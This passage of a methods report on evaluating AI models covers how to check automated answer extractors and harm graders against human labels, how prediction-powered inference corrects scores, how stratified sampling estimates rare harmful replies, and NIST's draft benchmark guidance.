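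To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the format on one set of questions and report the score on another. The network suggests a starting point of 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement, plus a handful for early experiments. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. The split makes the final score less precise because the score is based on fewer questions, only 200 to 300 from a benchmark of 1,000.

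An evaluation meant to predict how a product will behave should include the product's own format among those it tests. Kartáč and colleagues tested eight models on travel questions, such as which train is the last to arrive before sunset. They asked each question twice, once as an isolated problem and once at the end of a conversation in which the model acted as a booking assistant with tools. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems and much lower in conversation. Removing the tools and their schemas often raised the conversation scores, but not enough to close the gap.

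In conversation, the models often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards, even when the prompt did not ask for brevity. A test that used only isolated problems would have overestimated how well they work as assistants. The prompts did not prescribe an answer format, because real travellers would not ask for one. This made the test more realistic, but it required a model to extract the answers and people to check its output.

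Realistic tests are expensive to build, and each covers only one kind of use. Testing a model as a travel assistant would not show how it behaves in a medical form. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so evaluators can test only a few of the most common or most dangerous.

### Checking the extractor against human readers

Every extractor or grader needs a check against human labels, but a small or indirect check can give false confidence. Rabern and colleagues report that their extractor was 98% to 99% accurate on a random sample of 100 replies. But GPT-4o, which was also the extractor, first judged whether each extracted answer was faithful to the reply, and flagged five cases. A person then reviewed only those five and ten of the other 95, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case.

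The 98–99% figure is right only if GPT-4o flagged nearly all of its own mistakes. Checking ten of the 95 unflagged extractions can't establish this, because even if 23 of the 95 were wrong, a random ten would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The true error rate is probably much lower, since the task is easy for a strong model, but a person could have settled the question by reading the other 85 replies.

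Kartáč and colleagues did a far more thorough check, reading 30 randomly chosen replies for each combination of eight tasks, eight models and three versions of the test, 5,760 in total. Two people independently labelled 160 of them and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. The extractor's accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 98.8% across tasks, and from 93.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.6% for Command A. The five-point gap between models is large enough to distort a close comparison.

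This check covered 30% of the 19,200 replies in the main experiment. At the same rate, a test with 100,000 replies would need 30,000 human labels, which few evaluators can afford.

### Prediction-powered inference

Human labels can also correct the score through prediction-powered inference, the method that Kartáč and colleagues used. People check a random sample of *M* replies, and the evaluator subtracts the extractor's average error on that sample from its score on all *N* replies:

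$$\text{corrected score} = S_{\text{all}} - (S_{\text{sample}} - H_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *S* is the average score from the extractor's answers, and *H* is the average score from the answers people found in the same replies.

Suppose the extractor scores 80 of a model's 100 replies as correct. People check 30 of the replies and find that the extractor scored one correct reply as wrong. The extractor's average error on the sample is −1/30, or −3.3 percentage points, so the corrected score is 83.3%.

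The correction adds uncertainty, because it rests on only 30 labels. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\text{corrected score} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{errors}}}{M} + \frac{V_{\text{scores}}}{N}}$$

where $V_{\text{errors}}$ is the variance of the extractor's errors and $V_{\text{scores}}$ is the variance of the scores it produces.

The first term under the root is the uncertainty about the extractor's bias, and the second is the ordinary uncertainty of a test with *N* items. In the example, the correction changes the interval from 80% plus or minus 8 points to 83.3% plus or minus 10 points. With 300 labels and the same rate of extraction errors, the first term would be almost zero.

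The method can fail when errors are rare and the sample is small. If the extractor gets 3% of the scores wrong, a sample of 30 will contain no errors about 40% of the time. The formula then makes no correction and sets the first term to zero, so the interval is too narrow. This problem is smaller for an average over many tasks, like the one in the dialogue study, than for a single score.

The method also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the labeled replies are a random sample of the replies being scored. Kartáč and colleagues applied it separately to each task, model and version of the test, which is why they needed so many labels. This avoids the mistake Fiedler found when researchers apply one model's error rates to another.

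### A plan for 100,000 replies

Random checks are least informative when harm is rare. Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 graded replies, checks 300 at random and finds no grading errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 replies. If 100 of the 100,000 replies are truly harmful, the grader could have missed every one and still passed the check. The random sample of 300 replies would have a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones.

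A better plan divides the replies into groups and checks the suspicious groups more heavily. In the example below, the evaluator can collect 3,000 human labels. The borderline group could contain replies that two graders disagree on, or that combine a refusal with detailed information.

| Group | Replies | Read by people | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
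| Flagged as harmful | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Invalid, truncated or without a verdict | 300 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| Borderline | 1,500 | 500 | 10 | 30 |
| All others | 98,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 80 | 100 |

The estimate for each group is the number of harmful replies found, multiplied by the size of the group and divided by the number read. For example, people read a third of the borderline replies, so each harmful one they found counts as three. Without this weighting, the harmful rate would appear to be 2.7%, because people labelled 80 of 3,000 replies as harmful, but the estimated rate for the whole test is 0.1%.

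The plan also shows that the grader both flags harmless replies and misses harmful ones. It flagged 200 replies but caught only about 60 of the estimated 100 harmful ones. Correcting only the flagged replies would have removed the false alarms but left out the harmful replies the grader missed, giving an estimate of about 60.

A simple random sample of 3,000 would have contained about three harmful replies, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 290 for the total number of harmful replies. The grouped sample raises the lower end to about 85, because people have read most of the suspicious replies. It also gives the evaluator 80 harmful replies to study instead of three.

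The upper end of the estimate hardly improves. If a sample of 2,000 from the other 98,000 replies contains no harmful ones, that group could still contain up to about 147, and the total could be as high as about 270. Lowering the limit of 147 to 50 would take almost 6,000 labels from the large group alone. A second grader with a very broad definition of harm could help by moving more doubtful replies into the borderline group. It can't replace human labelling of a sample from the large group, since Schwinn and colleagues found replies that nearly all graders labelled wrongly.

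Comparing models requires even more labels. If the 100,000 replies came equally from ten models, the 2,000 labels for the large group would leave 200 per model. Each model could then have up to about 147 undetected harmful replies among its 9,800, making the results far too uncertain to rank the models.

Labeling 3,000 replies at one minute each takes 50 hours, and having a second reader label every reply doubles that. Evaluators can save time by having the second reader check only the borderline replies, where disagreements are most likely, and a small share of the rest.

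### Official guidance and shared software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to define the aims of an evaluation, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary.

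The network's July 2026 guide builds on AI 800-2 and still cites the initial draft. It supports several of the practices described here, recommending that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, consider using several graders, and keep complete logs. It lists prediction-powered inference as one way to make grader results more reliable. It also warns that automated grading can tempt evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know.

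This guidance has large gaps for safety tests. The network concentrates on capabilities and excludes tests of refusal and of how models tend to behave. A representative sample is also a weak check on rare harm, as the example with 300 replies shows. For large logs, the guide suggests searching for refusal phrases with keywords. This takes little effort, but phrase lists miss many indirect refusals, so the count is better treated as a minimum.

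NIST has since turned to human uplift studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the initial public draft of a separate document on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The network describes human uplift studies as tests of whether AI helps people perform a task better than they could with, say, an internet search. These studies depend less on extracting answers from replies, because they measure what people achieve. But they need human participants, so they can't replace automated tests that evaluators repeat for every new model.

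Shared software reduces the work involved in many of these practices. The network recommends evaluation frameworks such as UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which handle errors and keep logs in a standard form. Inspect also supports re-scoring and separate failure labels. Berriche and colleagues have released cybersecurity software that stores the denominator policy and other settings with each result. However, people who use a shared tool can also inherit its defaults. Inspect's accuracy figure, for example, treats a refusal like a wrong answer.

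Evaluators also need to read replies, even when they use software. The network recommends running a small trial before a full test, reading failed or unusual replies, and investigating large discrepancies with published scores. Reading a few of GPT-5.4's outputs on SecEval would have shown that they were all error messages before the code sent the other 2,000 requests.

The evidence does not settle which practices evaluators with small budgets should put first, but it favours storing outputs, labelling failures separately and publishing the rule for which replies count in the denominator, because these cost little and make later corrections possible. Human labels are more useful on flagged, invalid and borderline replies, provided that people also label some replies that look harmless. Testing extra formats is a lower priority when a test already uses the product's format, but a forced-choice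 safety test needs at least one comparison with free answers.
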